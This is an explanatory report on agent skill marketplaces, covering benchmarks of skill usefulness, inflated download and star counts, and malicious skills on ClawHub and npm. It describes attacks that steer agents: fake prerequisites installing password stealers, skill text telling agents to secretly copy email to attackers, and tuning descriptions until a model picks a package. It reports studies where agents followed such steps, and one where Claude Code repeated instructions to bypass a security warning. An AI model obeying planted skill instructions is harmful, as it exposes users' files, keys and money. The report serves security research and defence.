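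The selection of skills and tasks explains the gap between the two benchmarks better than the agents' starting scores or the choice of field. *SkillsBench* used high-quality skills and dropped tasks where skills made no difference, while *SWE-Skills-Bench* used public skills and built tasks around each skill's stated purpose. Agents in *SWE-Skills-Bench* already scored 76.6% without skills, so they could gain at most 23.4 points, but they gained only about 1.5% of that, whereas agents in *SkillsBench* gained 25.5% of the points available to them. The field doesn't explain the gap either, because software tasks in *SkillsBench* gained 11.6 points. The *SWE-Skills-Bench* result is the better guide for someone about to install a public software skill.

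### Marketplace skills on the same tasks

Cheng and colleagues tested marketplace skills on the *SkillsBench* tasks, which helps separate the quality of the skills from the choice of tasks. On 20 August 2026 they collected 124,425 records from ClawHub and claude-plugins.dev, a community site for Claude Code. Removing incomplete records, skills with fewer than 100 downloads, skills not in English, and duplicates left 37,596 skills.

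They first ran all 87 tasks with the benchmark's own skills, using three models (GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.5-27B) in three harnesses (Codex, OpenCode and OpenClaw). Scores rose in all nine configurations, by 4.6 to 19.5 points. Unlike in *SkillsBench*, the instructions told agents to consult the skills, so these gains include any effect of that request.

The marketplace comparison used the 23 tasks that come with a single skill and the best harness for each model. A keyword search picked 200 candidate skills for each task, a filter for similar meaning cut these to 50, and Claude Opus 4.6 ranked the five most relevant. The agents then tried all five.

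| Configuration | No skill | Benchmark's skill | First-ranked marketplace skill | Average of five marketplace skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 36.2% | 49.3% | 42.0% | 40.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash in OpenClaw | 29.0% | 44.9% | 40.6% | 39.1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B in OpenCode | 17.4% | 18.8% | 14.5% | 16.5% |

Marketplace skills did worse than the benchmark's skills in all three configurations, which supports the view that *SkillsBench* is an optimistic case. But the marketplace skills still helped two of the three models noticeably. So ordinary public skills can be useful if the task needs one and someone has searched carefully for a match.

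In the study, the same skills raised the pass rate in some configurations and lowered it in others on 32 of the 87 tasks (36.78%). Chance alone could produce much of this. If agents passed a task half the time in every configuration, with or without the skill, then with only three runs per condition there would be about a 95% chance of an apparent gain in at least one of the nine configurations and an apparent loss in at least one other.

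Some of the variation is real, though. In an exam-scheduling task, the skills recommended a demanding mathematical method. DeepSeek in Codex passed all three runs without the skills and ran out of time in all three with them. GPT-5.5 passed every run with the same skills, and in one of them it switched to a simpler method when the first got stuck. Another example is the vitest-unit-testing skill, which raised GPT-5.4-mini's score in Codex by 41 points because, without the skill, the model usually failed to install the software it needed to run its tests. The other three configurations already installed it in at least nine of ten tasks, so they had little to gain from the skill.

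Ranking skills by relevance also did not always put the best one first. The 23 tasks and three configurations make 69 groups, and in 16 of them (23.19%) the first-ranked skill did worse than at least one of the other four. All five skills did equally well in 42 groups, so the first-ranked skill did worse than another in 16 of the 27 groups where the choice affected the result.

Cheng and colleagues then tried a different ranking. They had a language model split each task into basic operations and check what each skill offered for them. A skill scored 1 for an operation it fully supported, 0.5 for partial support, 0 for none, and −1 if it contradicted the task, and its final score was the average. One task was to clean up laboratory data in mixed units. The skill that originally ranked highest could convert units only if the user already knew them. In the new ranking, it ranked below a skill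 that also covered incomplete rows and implausible values.

This raised the pass rate of the first choice by 4.35 percentage points in two configurations and 5.80 in the third, or three, three and four extra passes over 69 runs each. The team devised the method after seeing results on the same tasks, and they say it needs testing on new ones. It could improve search with little computation, since ranking the skills doesn't require running them, but the evidence so far is limited.

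Skills can also work better together if someone plans how to combine them, an effect that testing each skill alone would miss. On 41 tasks with three or more skills, adding a plan that specified which files each step should pass to the next raised pass rates by 6.5 to 11.4 points.

### How many runs a test needs

A standard formula gives the approximate number of runs for each condition:

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 2p(1-p)}{\delta^2}$$

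Here $p$ is the pass rate without the item and $\delta$ is the gain you want to detect. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so a useless item will appear to have an effect one time in 20. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so the test will detect a real gain of size $\delta$ four times out of five.

With a pass rate of 50%, detecting a gain of 10 percentage points takes about 390 runs with the item and 390 without. Detecting a gain of 1.2 points, the average in the first version of *SWE-Skills-Bench*, takes about 27,000 of each, because the number of runs needed is inversely proportional to the square of the gain.

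The formula assumes that all runs are independent. Running the same tasks in both conditions is more efficient, because tasks easy enough to pass both times or hard enough to fail both times add no noise. For pairs, you replace $2p(1-p)$ with the share of pairs whose results differ. If that share is 30%, then 235 pairs are enough for a 10-point gain and about 16,000 for a 1.2-point gain. The pairs should cover many different tasks, because rerunning the same 20 folders would show Tom only whether the skill helps with those folders.

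Testing each of ClawHub's 85,000 or more skills with 235 pairs would take about 40 million runs, or $20 million at 50 cents a run. This would cover only one configuration and miss most small gains. Testing only the 1,000 most-installed skills would cost about $235,000, which a large company could easily afford. If all 1,000 were useless, about 50 would still appear to help or harm by chance, so the registry would need to repeat the test on any skill that stood out.

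Writing the tasks may be harder than paying for the runs. Every skill needs tasks that suit it and a reliable way to score attempts at them. The *SkillsBench* team accepted 22% of submissions, and a maintainer spent at least half an hour on each one that passed the automated checks. AI can do this work faster. In *Beyond Gain*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) had one model write tasks for 1,251 public skills and another score the attempts. But many of the tasks were poor tests. On nearly half of the tasks that their main model did well on without the skill, the skill didn't clearly help any of the other three models either.

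### How results expire

A test result applies to one version of a skill, and publishers keep changing their skills. In *Agent Skill Evolution*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) sampled 7,959 skill files and found that at least 40% had been revised. More than half of the revisions they studied changed a rule or procedure, so an old result may be weak evidence about the current version.

*Before the Next Rollout* (2026) reports that updating a model can change how useful a skill is, even if the skill's text stays the same. One reason is that the new model may already be able to do what the skill teaches. In *Beyond Gain*, Qwen3.6-27B scored at least 80% without the skill on about a quarter of the tasks that passed the team's checks. The true share is probably higher, because the team had already removed tasks that were too easy for this model.

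A skill can show zero gain because the agent already passes every task without it, or because the agent fails some tasks and the skill doesn't raise its pass rate. Of the 39 skills with no gain in the first version of *SWE-Skills-Bench*, 24 were the first kind and 15 were the second. A marketplace could reasonably stop recommending the 24 to users of that model, but the 15 need repair or a different model. To tell these cases apart, users need to see the pass rates with and without the skill, as well as the difference.

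A better model can gain either more or less from skills than its predecessor. *SkillsBench* found that the gain fell from 11.1 points with Claude Opus 4.7 to 8.4 with Opus 4.8 in the same harness, but rose from 16.8 with MiniMax M2.7 to 23.3 with MiniMax M3. A stronger model may need less advice but be better at following it. *Agent Skill Evolution* found that older and newer models benefited about equally from new rules in a skill. Those rules named particular commands or file paths, many of them specific to one project, which a model can't know from general training. By the same logic, Ines's list of suppliers should stay useful for longer than her advice on finding the date in a PDF.

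An old skill can even become a hindrance. *SkillForge* (2026) calls this "delayed obsolescence" and finds that it happens mostly because a skill holds an improving model to a rigid procedure. The experiments used only a small model, so the problem may be more or less common with larger ones. *Repo2Skill-Evo* (2026) points out that a skill written for one release of a program may also be wrong for the next.

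Nobody knows how long a typical result stays valid. *Agent Skill Evaluation and Evolution* (Ding, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) surveyed work up to May 2026 and found no benchmark that tracked skills through repeated revisions. A marketplace would therefore have to guess when to retest, or retest after every major model release, which multiplies the cost.

### Test results on listings

ClawHub's listings, as OpenClaw describes them, don't include pass rates with and without the skill. According to Han and colleagues, there is no standard way to test a skill before installing it. Tessl, which has a framework for evaluating skills, has released a public dataset of evaluations, and *Beyond Gain* used part of it. Most people installing a skill have to rely on its popularity instead. Popularity is a doubtful substitute, because every marketplace skill that Cheng and colleagues tested had at least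 100 downloads, yet on average those skills did not improve Qwen's results.

A useful test result on a listing would give both pass rates, the number of tasks, the version of the skill, the model, the harness and the date. It would also matter who ran the test, because publishers who choose their own tasks can pick flattering ones, just as PromptBase's sellers pick flattering samples. Publishers can also write the answers into the skill. This happened by accident in *SkillsBench*, where the best result for a self-written skill came from one that listed the exact items the scoring program would check. The benchmark's reviewers screen submitted skills for file names, numbers and expected outputs that belong to a single task. A registry would need similar checks and would have to keep at least some of its tasks secret from publishers.

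## Ratings, stars and download counts

Popularity figures cost a marketplace almost nothing to collect, because users produce them by downloading, installing and clicking. Most listings show them, and many sites use them to decide which items people see first. However, the figures count different things, and some are very easy to inflate.

### What each figure counts

Anyone with a GitHub account can star a repository without running its code. Shen and Sood explain in *Social Proof is in the Pudding* (2026) that users star a repository to bookmark it, to show their followers that they approve of it, or to support its maintainer.

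GitHub stars also apply to a whole repository. If Ines added invoice-renamer to someone else's collection of skills that already had 60,000 stars, an index that shows repository stars, such as SkillsMP, would list her skill with 60,000 stars before anyone had tried it. If she put the same files in a new repository of her own, they would start with no stars, and SkillsMP would leave them out until the repository had two.

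A download is a request for an item's files. On ClawHub, a person, an agent or any other program can make one without an account. Installs are a stricter measure. According to OpenClaw's *Telemetry*, ClawHub counts each user once per item, and only if the user is logged in to the command-line tool and hasn't turned reporting off. Uninstalling a skill doesn't lower its install count or even its count of "current" installs, which leaves out only users who have deleted their usage data.

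These rules can make the figures for one item look inconsistent. The listing for *Leaderboard*, a score-keeping skill by bytesagain4, showed 180 downloads, no installs and no stars. Programs may have made many of the downloads, or people may have installed the skill without logging in, so the figures don't mean that anything is wrong with it.

The index skills.sh counts installs made with its own command-line tool. According to Vercel's *About skills.sh*, the site removes duplicates every hour and then discards the identifier it used to recognise them. This protects privacy, but it probably also means that someone who reinstalls a skill the next day is counted twice. Vercel also merges the counts of a skill that appears under several names, for example after its owner renames an account.

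| Signal | What adds one | Who can add to it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub star | A click | Anyone with a GitHub account | Covers a whole repository |
| ClawHub download | A request for the files | Anyone, including programs | Doesn't show that anyone used the item |
| ClawHub install | A user's first reported install | Logged-in users | Doesn't fall when people uninstall |
| skills.sh install | An install with the site's tool | Anyone who runs the tool | May count the same person again later |
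| PromptBase rating | A score after a purchase | Buyers | Covers only what a buyer can notice |

### How the figures affect search results

OpenClaw's *HTTP API* says that ClawHub ranks search results by how closely each skill matches the meaning of the query, with a bonus if the skill's name contains the exact words and a small bonus for popularity. The popularity bonus is logarithmic, so going from 10 downloads to 100 helps as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000. It is also capped, so downloads above the cap don't help at all. This limits the advantage of established skills, but it also lets the first hundred false downloads add as much to a skill's score as thousands of later ones.

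Popularity matters more when people browse without a query. ClawHub can sort its catalogue by downloads, stars, installs over the past seven days, or a "recommended" order based on engagement and recency. If a program requests skills sorted by total installs, ClawHub sorts them by downloads instead, which are easier to inflate.

A skill that starts near the top of a ranking can stay there because people install what they see. Vercel's own skills led the skills.sh ranking in January 2026. One of the site's developers explained in *Show HN*, a discussion on the technology forum Hacker News, that Vercel had launched the installation tool together with one of those skills. The skills may well be good, but their ranking partly reflected this head start.

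Experiments have given conflicting results on how far people follow ratings, stars and download counts. In 2006, the sociologists Salganik, Dodds and Watts set up an artificial music market and showed some listeners how often others had downloaded each song. This made the higher-ranked songs even more successful. Shen and Sood ran a similar test with software in 2023 and found no effect. They picked 100 of 622 new Python packages at random and asked acquaintances to star the packages' GitHub repositories. They also bought 50 stars for each of 25 of these packages. Compared with the control group, the median repository gained 19 stars from acquaintances alone and 69 when stars were also bought. Over the following months, neither group's downloads differed detectably from those of the other packages. In a second experiment, they used a script to download each of 4,814 packages 100 times, and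 other people's downloads didn't rise afterwards.

Developers have good reason to look beyond a star count, since a bad package can break their work. But the experiments were too small to rule out moderate effects, and Shen and Sood deliberately kept their star purchases too small to put a package on GitHub's trending list. They tested whether people respond to a bigger number on a page they have already found. A false count can also change which page people find, as two incidents on ClawHub showed.

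### Two inflated skills on ClawHub

In January 2026, the security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly published a skill called "What Would Elon Do" on ClawHub, then called ClawdHub. The skill promised to help people make decisions like Elon Musk. OpenClaw was changing its name from Clawdbot to Moltbot at the time. According to 404 Media's *Silicon Valley's Favorite New AI Agent Has Serious Security Flaws*, the skill only displayed a message telling users that O'Reilly had harmlessly hacked them.

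O'Reilly then made the site record more than 4,000 false downloads. He told The Stack that the site didn't limit repeated requests or check whether they all came from the same person. The skill went to the top of the download chart, and developers in seven countries downloaded it before he ended the experiment.

By March, ClawHub had added both protections, limiting the rate of requests and counting at most one download of a skill per hour from the same user or internet address. But *Hijacking trust*, by the security company Silverfort, reports that the site's programmers had accidentally left open a second way to raise the counter, with neither check. Silverfort published a skill for managing Outlook email and calendars, whose script also sent the company each user's name and the network name of their computer. More than 20,000 fake download requests put the skill first in its category.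 Over six days, it ran about 3,900 times in more than 50 cities, including at several public companies. Silverfort reported the flaw on 16 March 2026, and ClawHub fixed it within 24 hours.

Neither demonstration included an identical skill without false downloads, so the results can't show exactly how many installations the ranking caused. One user could also account for many of the 3,900 runs. Still, a new skill from an unknown publisher would be unlikely to spread so quickly without the inflated ranking. The fix corrected a programming error, and the hourly limit slows inflation, but a publisher who controls many accounts or addresses can still add false downloads.

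Malicious skills have reached large audiences too. JFrog's *Anatomy of a Deception* describes one on ClawHub that had over 5,000 downloads in less than three weeks, and The Next Web's *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* covers a test skill, made by researchers, that reportedly reached 26,000 agents. Some of the ClawHub skill's downloads may be fake. If they are real, they show how many people may need help, but in neither case are they evidence that the skill is safe.

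### Bought stars on GitHub

Several indexes take their items from GitHub, which has an established trade in fake stars, usually sold in batches of 50 or 100. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2026) measured this trade with a program, StarScout, that searched GitHub's public activity record from July 2019 to December 2024 for two patterns. One is an account that stars a single repository and then does almost nothing else. The other is a group of at least 50 accounts that star the same ten or more repositories, with at least 25 of the accounts starring each repository within a 30-day period.

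StarScout flagged about 6 million of 326 million stars (just under 2%) as suspected fakes. To avoid accusing repositories that fake accounts had starred only as camouflage, the team counted a repository as having run a fake-star campaign only if suspected fakes made up more than half its stars in at least one month and more than a tenth overall. 18,617 repositories met both criteria. At the peak, in July 2024, almost 17% of the repositories that gained 50 or more stars that month had run a campaign.

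There is good evidence that the method for detecting fake stars works, although the public record can't prove that a particular star is fake. The method flagged 81% of the repositories in a separately confirmed malware campaign. By January 2025, 90% of all flagged repositories had disappeared from GitHub, compared with 5% of other repositories with at least 50 stars. Most of the deleted repositories had names advertising pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency bots, and they probably spread malware. Among the flagged repositories still online, AI projects were the largest group apart from spam and phishing.

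The fake stars brought little real attention. A 1% increase in a repository's fake stars was associated with 0.07% more real stars the next month and 0.03% more the month after, while a 1% increase in real stars was associated with 0.36% more the next month. After two months, the association with fake stars turned slightly negative. This doesn't prove that fake stars put people off, because maintainers who buy stars may also neglect their projects. A malware publisher doesn't need lasting attention, and about 84% of the repositories with fake-star campaigns were active for less than ten days.

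Two other recent studies are narrower. *Weaponizing the Commons* (2026) collected 392 examples of abuse on GitHub, including fake stars, which it detected with StarScout, and falsely listed contributors. *Adoption and Ecosystem Health* (2026) examined stars on open-source frameworks for building multi-agent systems. It flags a star that meets at least two of three conditions: the account is no more than a week old, the account's profile is empty, and the repository received 50 or more stars in the same hour. Langflow was among the three repositories with the highest share of flagged stars, most of which came from accounts created the day they starred it.

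Those stars may be bought, but a beginner who joins GitHub to star a much-discussed project also has a new account and an empty profile. AI projects attract many such beginners, which makes it hard to tell real stars from bought ones. Neither study gives a rate for GitHub as a whole in 2026. The figure of almost 17% describes one month in 2024, and today's rate may be higher or lower.

### The arithmetic of ratings

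Sites that collect scores usually show their average, which is easy to move while an item has few ratings. Suppose an item has $n$ ratings with mean $m$, and its publisher wants to raise the mean to $t$ on a scale with maximum $v$. After $k$ top ratings, the mean is $(nm + kv)/(n + k)$. Setting this equal to $t$ and solving for $k$ gives

$$k = \frac{n(t - m)}{v - t}$$

If 20 people have given a prompt an average rating of 3.8 out of 5, its seller needs 28 more five-star ratings (20 × 0.7 ÷ 0.5) to raise the average to 4.5. With 400 ratings at the same average, the seller would need 560 more.

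Lowering a rival item's average takes far fewer ratings than restoring it. If an item has 20 ratings averaging 4.6, four one-star ratings lower its average to 4.0, because one star is so far below 4.6. The item then needs 36 five-star ratings to get back to 4.6.

A site can make small samples count for less by giving every item some imaginary ratings to start with, known as a prior. If the prior is $C$ ratings with mean $\mu$, the item's score is

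$$\frac{C\mu + nm}{C + n}$$

With a prior of 20 ratings at 4.0, an item with five perfect ratings scores (80 + 25) ÷ 25 = 4.20, and an item with 400 ratings that average 4.6 scores (80 + 1,840) ÷ 420 = 4.57. The item with 400 ratings therefore ranks first, whereas a plain average would rank it second, with 4.6 against 5.0.

This corrects the ranking of items that had a few lucky ratings or whose first reviewers were the publisher's friends. It also makes cheating somewhat harder, since a prompt with 20 ratings averaging 3.8 now needs 48 false ratings to reach 4.5. But false ratings still count the same as honest ones. A new item with 27 fake perfect ratings scores 4.574, just ahead of an item that earned 4.571 from 400 honest users. The method also holds back good new items, because every item starts at 4.0.

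Early ratings matter even more if they influence what people try next. In *Hijacking online reviews*, Fujisaki and Yang (2026) simulated a site with 50 items, where users tended to choose items with high averages and then rated them honestly. A single dishonest reviewer gave the worst item the top mark and the best item the lowest. These two ratings noticeably distorted the final ranking when the items had no earlier ratings, but they barely reduced the overall accuracy of the scores when each item already had five or more honest ratings.

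Fujisaki and Yang suggest that sites should wait for a minimum number of honest ratings before giving popularity much prominence. That seems sensible, but they simulated only one attacker, and five honest ratings wouldn't protect an item's rivals from a publisher with 27 fake accounts.

### What honest users can't rate

Honest ratings are useful only for qualities that users can observe. If invoice-renamer secretly sent invoices to a stranger, a thousand users could still give it five stars because it renamed their files well. More ratings would reduce the random error in its average score, but they wouldn't reveal the leak, because none of the raters would know about it.

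Publishers can also hide theft from users who do look. Silverfort disguised the data collection in its test skill as routine usage reporting. A victim may discover weeks later that somebody has used a stolen password, and by then it can be hard to tell which of 30 installed items took it. Even if the victim posts a one-star review as a warning, it barely affects the rating of an item with 400 good reviews. Lowering the plain average from 4.6 to 4.5 would take 12 one-star reviews.

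Many items have no feedback. The Leaderboard skill had no stars after 180 downloads, and ClawHub's 85,000 or more skills can't all be popular. An obscure skill may have no complaints only because nobody has examined it.

### When an agent chooses

An agent searching for a skill may use popularity to choose one without the user knowing. When Silverfort asked OpenClaw to find a skill for managing email and calendars, the agent picked the one with the inflated download count and explained that it had the highest score. Downloads contributed to that score, so the false count influenced the agent as well as people.

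Descriptions can matter even more, because a model choosing between tools sees each tool's name, description and list of inputs, but not the program behind it. In *From Docs to Descriptions*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 10,831 MCP servers and tested how models choose between servers that do the same job. The models picked a server with a clear, complete description 72% of the time, compared with 20% expected by chance.

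Preferring items with good descriptions is reasonable if the descriptions are true, although a relevant item isn't always useful. ClawHub advises publishers to put the words people search for in a skill's name and summary. But a dishonest publisher can follow the same advice, and writing a good description may be cheaper than buying stars.

Island's *AgentBaiting* (2026) describes a malware campaign called FakeGit. Island, which makes a browser for businesses, found about 7,600 malicious GitHub repositories, of which more than 800 posed as skills or MCP servers. The attackers copied real projects, closely imitated real developers' profiles, and instructed users to download and run a file that installed a password stealer. The fake skills and servers appeared more than 600 times on public indexes such as LobeHub, Glama and MCP.so. Some indexes reproduced the attackers' instructions, including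 the download link.

Few of the fakes that Island lists had many stars. A copy of a well-known skill collection had 63, compared with more than 67,000 for the original. A fake server for Walmart data had five. Gemini still listed it first when Island asked for a free Walmart MCP server, and ChatGPT called it the best place to start. When asked for a skill for writing cinematic prompts, Claude Code recommended a harmless one, but it offered a malicious one as an alternative and repeated the attackers' instructions to click past a security warning. In other runs, it looked more closely at the files and refused to recommend the malicious skill.

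Island doesn't say how often each outcome occurred, so its tests show that agents can make this mistake but not how likely they are to. Its figure of more than 14 million downloads covers about 200 repositories in the whole campaign, not just the AI items, and a download doesn't mean that anyone ran the file.

A second campaign, PromptMink, targeted npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. Pezo (2026), in *Claude adds malware to crypto agent*, attributes it to a North Korean group known as Famous Chollima and counts 60 packages in more than 300 versions over seven months. The group's bait packages offered working functions for cryptocurrency projects and contained no malicious code, but installing one also installed other packages that stole passwords and keys. When npm removed a malicious package, the group replaced it and kept the bait, along with whatever reputation the bait had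 earned.

Pezo, a researcher at the security company ReversingLabs, suspects that coding agents were the real targets, because the documentation was full of long boasts about how well each package did its job. Two known cases fit this explanation. In January 2026, an agent on Moltbook, a forum for AI agents, wrote that one of the bait packages had a function it needed. In February, Claude Opus co-wrote a change that added the same package to a cryptocurrency trading agent. These cases show that the bait worked on agents, but they don't establish whom the group meant to target.

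Pezo also notes that attackers can test a description on a model before they publish it. They can ask a widely used model to choose a package, then rewrite their documentation until the model picks theirs. They can't rehearse this way with the particular person they hope to deceive. A description that succeeds may then affect many users of that model.

### What popularity figures are good for

Popularity figures are useful because they exist for every item and update automatically, while tests of whether a skill helps cover only a tiny part of the market. A large number of genuine users also makes it more likely that somebody has noticed an obvious fault, such as a script that never runs. When two harmless skills do the same thing, choosing the one with more users is a sensible shortcut.

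The figures are more reliable when each addition requires evidence of use. On PromptBase, posting 28 false reviews of a $2.99 prompt would require 28 purchases, costing about $84 minus whatever the seller gets back. ClawHub counts each logged-in user only once in its install count, which makes that count harder to inflate than downloads. Both methods make the figures harder to fake, though neither ensures that a reviewer is honest.

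Without such evidence, an open rating system can fill up with fakes. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) examined ERC-8004, a public system for rating AI agents, on Ethereum and two other blockchains. The rules forbid owners to rate their own agents, but the system rarely ties a rating to a verifiable transaction. Fabricating a reputation typically cost less than six cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two. Depending on the blockchain, between 59% and 91% of reviewers appeared to be coordinated fakes. Without their ratings, 16% of the rated agents on Ethereum had no valid feedback left, compared with 78% and 87% on the other two.

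Sites could also adopt Shen and Sood's proposal to show how quickly a repository's stars arrived, how old the accounts behind them are, and how many of those accounts belong to people who have written a substantial amount of code. Users could then see a sudden jump in stars from new, empty accounts. Account age alone won't be enough, because He and colleagues found that accounts in the coordinated groups stayed active for about as long as ordinary ones.

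Registries can also use install counts to decide which skills to check first. A fault in a skill with 10,000 users can do more harm than the same fault in a skill with ten, so it makes sense to test and review the most-installed skills before the rest. Inflating a skill's count would then draw reviewers' attention to it as well as the public's.

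## What malicious items do and how common they are

A malicious item is one that its publisher built to harm the people who install it, or to harm others through them. A vulnerable item has a weakness that an attacker could use, usually because its author was careless. Published figures for the share of bad skills run from 0.16% to 46.8%, partly because some count only malicious skills and others include vulnerable or suspicious ones. Almost all of this research is about skills rather than prompts, plugins or MCP servers.

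### Code, instructions and downloads

An attacker can put malicious code in a skill, write harmful instructions for the agent to follow, or use the skill to ask people to install a malicious outside program.

Harmful code can be hard to spot even in a small skill. Koi (2026), a security company that audited ClawHub, found two skills for the betting site Polymarket that had a working search function. One line among hundreds gave an outsider control of the machine whenever somebody searched, so a reviewer who looked only at the installation steps would have missed it. Liu and colleagues, who found the math-calculator skill with the hidden connection, also found a near copy of a legitimate presentation skill. Its text was 98.3% identical to the original's, but three added lines told the agent to run a script that secretly uploaded the user's files.

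Instructions can do harm without any code. One email skill in the same study instructed the agent to send blind copies to an attacker without asking or telling the user. A skill for the messaging service Slack forbade the agent to use its tool for asking the user questions. A check that covers only code would pass both. It would also have nothing to check in most ClawHub skills. *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (2026) found executable code in only 44.3% of the 48,682 ClawHub skills it collected in March.

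With an outside download, the attacker keeps the harmful program outside the skill and writes instructions that present it as a helper program the skill needs, with directions for getting it. *MalSkillBench* (2026) found a fake prerequisite of this kind in 607 of 703 malicious skills from ClawHub (86.3%). A few large campaigns dominate that collection, so the figure mostly reflects the habits of a few attackers. Attackers can replace the download without changing the skill, and they can put it in a password-protected archive that antivirus programs can't open.

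### What attackers take

Many of the early malicious skills on ClawHub delivered Atomic macOS Stealer, a program that criminals rent on Telegram for $500 to $1,000 a month. The security company Trend Micro analyzed a version that came with OpenClaw skills. This version displayed a fake dialogue box to get the Mac's password, then collected documents, Apple Notes and the contents of the keychain, where a Mac stores passwords and private keys. It could also take saved passwords and card details from 19 browsers, and files from 150 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet. Money stolen from these wallets is rarely recovered.

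Agents also hold secrets, chiefly API keys, which are codes that let a program use an online service and charge the key's owner. Koi found a weather skill that sent OpenClaw's file of these keys to an outside address. Other attackers target the agent itself. A skill called Plan Refine redirected the agent's requests to the attacker's server, which exposed every prompt and document the user gave the agent.

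A malicious skill doesn't need to break into anything, because its scripts and any helper program usually run with the user's own permissions. Once a user approves a skill, it can read and write files, download code and open network connections without asking again. In *Agent Skills in the Wild*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) use the term "consent gap" for the mismatch between what users approve and what a skill does. In December 2025, researchers at Cato CTRL demonstrated this using a GIF-making skill that could also download and run ransomware.

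An agent also has access to accounts its user has logged in to. Unit 42, the threat research team at security company Palo Alto Networks, points out that a malicious skill can act through those sessions. If the agent can send email, the skill can send email as the user, and the email provider has no reason to suspect the message.

### The ClawHavoc campaign

At the start of February 2026, Koi reported that it had audited all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones. An OpenClaw agent helped with the research, and Oren Yomtov validated every finding. Of the 341 skills, 335 used nearly identical tactics, and Koi named the campaign behind them ClawHavoc.

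The skills covered topics that might attract users. There were 111 cryptocurrency tools, 57 YouTube utilities and 34 Polymarket bots. Another 29 had names close to that of ClawHub's own command-line tool, to catch people who mistyped it. Many listings differed only in a random suffix. The documentation looked professional but included an instruction to install a helper program first. The helper was a keylogger on Windows and Atomic Stealer on Macs.

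Other early audits of ClawHub gave very different counts. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, 2026), a report from the security company Snyk, confirmed 76 malicious skills among 3,984. Eight were still available when the report came out on 5 February. *ClawdPwned* judged 49 of 2,556 skills likely to be malicious. Unit 42 cites a Bitdefender figure of about 17% for the skills Bitdefender analysed in the first weeks. The Snyk team says it didn't have time to review every skill its scanner flagged, which is probably one reason for its low count.

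By 16 February, Koi had found 824 malicious skills, but ClawHub had grown to more than 10,700, so the malicious share fell from 11.9% to 7.7%. The new finds included fake security scanners. Antiy, another security company, later reported in *ClawHavoc* that at least 1,184 malicious skills had appeared on ClawHub at some point.

Others have since cited that total as a percentage. *SkillGate* (2026), for example, describes 1,184 malicious packages as roughly 20% of listed skills. But the 1,184 include skills that ClawHub had already removed, and Antiy found 3,498 skills on the site after the removals. Dividing a running total by the number of skills listed on one day doesn't give the malicious share of the skills on offer or of all skills ever published.

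*From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) examined a snapshot of 66,157 ClawHub skills from 20 April and confirmed 627 as malicious. Two accounts had published 552 of these (88%). Antiy also lists the larger of the two accounts as the biggest source of malicious skills in its own count, so much of the April total probably dates from the February wave. By 15 July, only 23 of the 627 were still identifiable in ClawHub's public records.

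ClawHub responded to the first reports by adding automated checks of skills, using VirusTotal, a service that combines many antivirus programs, and its own review system, ClawScan. Unit 42 then studied the marketplace from February to May and found five harmful skills that people could still download.

Two of the five, published on 17 May, posed as assistants for users of TradingView, a financial charting site. They reused ClawHavoc's fake prerequisite with a new server and a different password stealer. A third delivered Atomic Stealer from one of the original campaign's servers, which was still active more than three months after its exposure.

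The other two skills made money without stealing passwords. One, money-radar, offered advice on banks and brokers to users in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. Before answering any financial question, the agent had to fetch a list of about 60 products from the publisher's site and recommend them through links that paid the publisher a commission. The publisher could change the list at any time. The other, letssendit, got agents to pool their users' cryptocurrency to launch a new token, which the operator bought first at the lowest price. Antivirus programs have little to detect in such skills because the harm comes from the advice and the trades.

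OpenClaw deleted all five skills and banned the accounts after Unit 42 reported them. Five cases are too few to tell how common such skills were, but new malicious skills kept arriving after the clean-up.

### Whether agents obey malicious skills

Many of these attacks work only if the agent follows the skill's instructions. In early 2026, Trend Micro used OpenClaw to test how different models responded to a skill that listed a program as a fake prerequisite. Claude Opus 4.5 recognised the trick and stopped. GPT-4o either installed the program silently or kept prompting the user to install it. The comparison was informal and newer models have since replaced both, so it is mainly of historical interest.

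*Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, August 2026) reports a much larger test. The test used 471 commands from Atomic Red Team, a public library of known attack techniques. Six language models each wrote a harmless-sounding description of every command, producing 2,826 skill files. Every file presented its command as a required setup step.

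The team tested two agents, Gemini CLI running Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen Code running Qwen3-Coder-Plus. Each agent had two minutes to work on a simple web app in a folder that contained one of the files. The team asked it to look at the available skills and carry out the necessary steps without stopping to ask, and the harness approved every action automatically.

Gemini CLI accepted the malicious step in 95.5% to 96.1% of runs, and Qwen Code in 71.6% to 74.0%. The lower figure in each range is the majority vote of three small language models that read the transcripts. The higher figure adds some clear promises to run the command that the majority had missed. The three models' individual estimates for Qwen Code ranged from 22.4% to 94.8%. A person who labelled a sample without seeing the models' votes arrived at about 71%, which makes the combined figure more believable despite that wide range.

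The agents explicitly recognised a danger in only 112 of 5,629 runs, or 2%. Most of the attacks that failed did so because the agent overlooked the setup step or went on to the web app without doing it. The agents differed most on commands that send data off the machine, which Gemini CLI accepted 95.5% of the time and Qwen Code 38.5%.

These rates measure what an agent said it would do. Only one of the 5,629 runs produced confirmation that the command ran, which Yang and colleagues attribute to the two-minute limit and the restricted test environment. They call their rates a lower bound on the risk because more elaborate attacks might work better, but that seems too strong. A declared intention doesn't always end in harm, and the order to proceed without asking probably made the agents more compliant than they would be in a harness that requests approval. The experiment is still good evidence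 that these two agents rarely questioned a skill's setup instructions.

Neither model was among the strongest available by then. *Beyond the Payload* (2026) tested newer ones, though with malicious text planted in a code repository instead of a marketplace skill. Attacks succeeded most often against Codex with GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and least often against Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6. In every configuration, attacks worked best and agents gave the fewest warnings when the user had asked the agent to run the project's tests. Users therefore can't assume that a recent model will refuse malicious instructions.

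### A count based on behaviour

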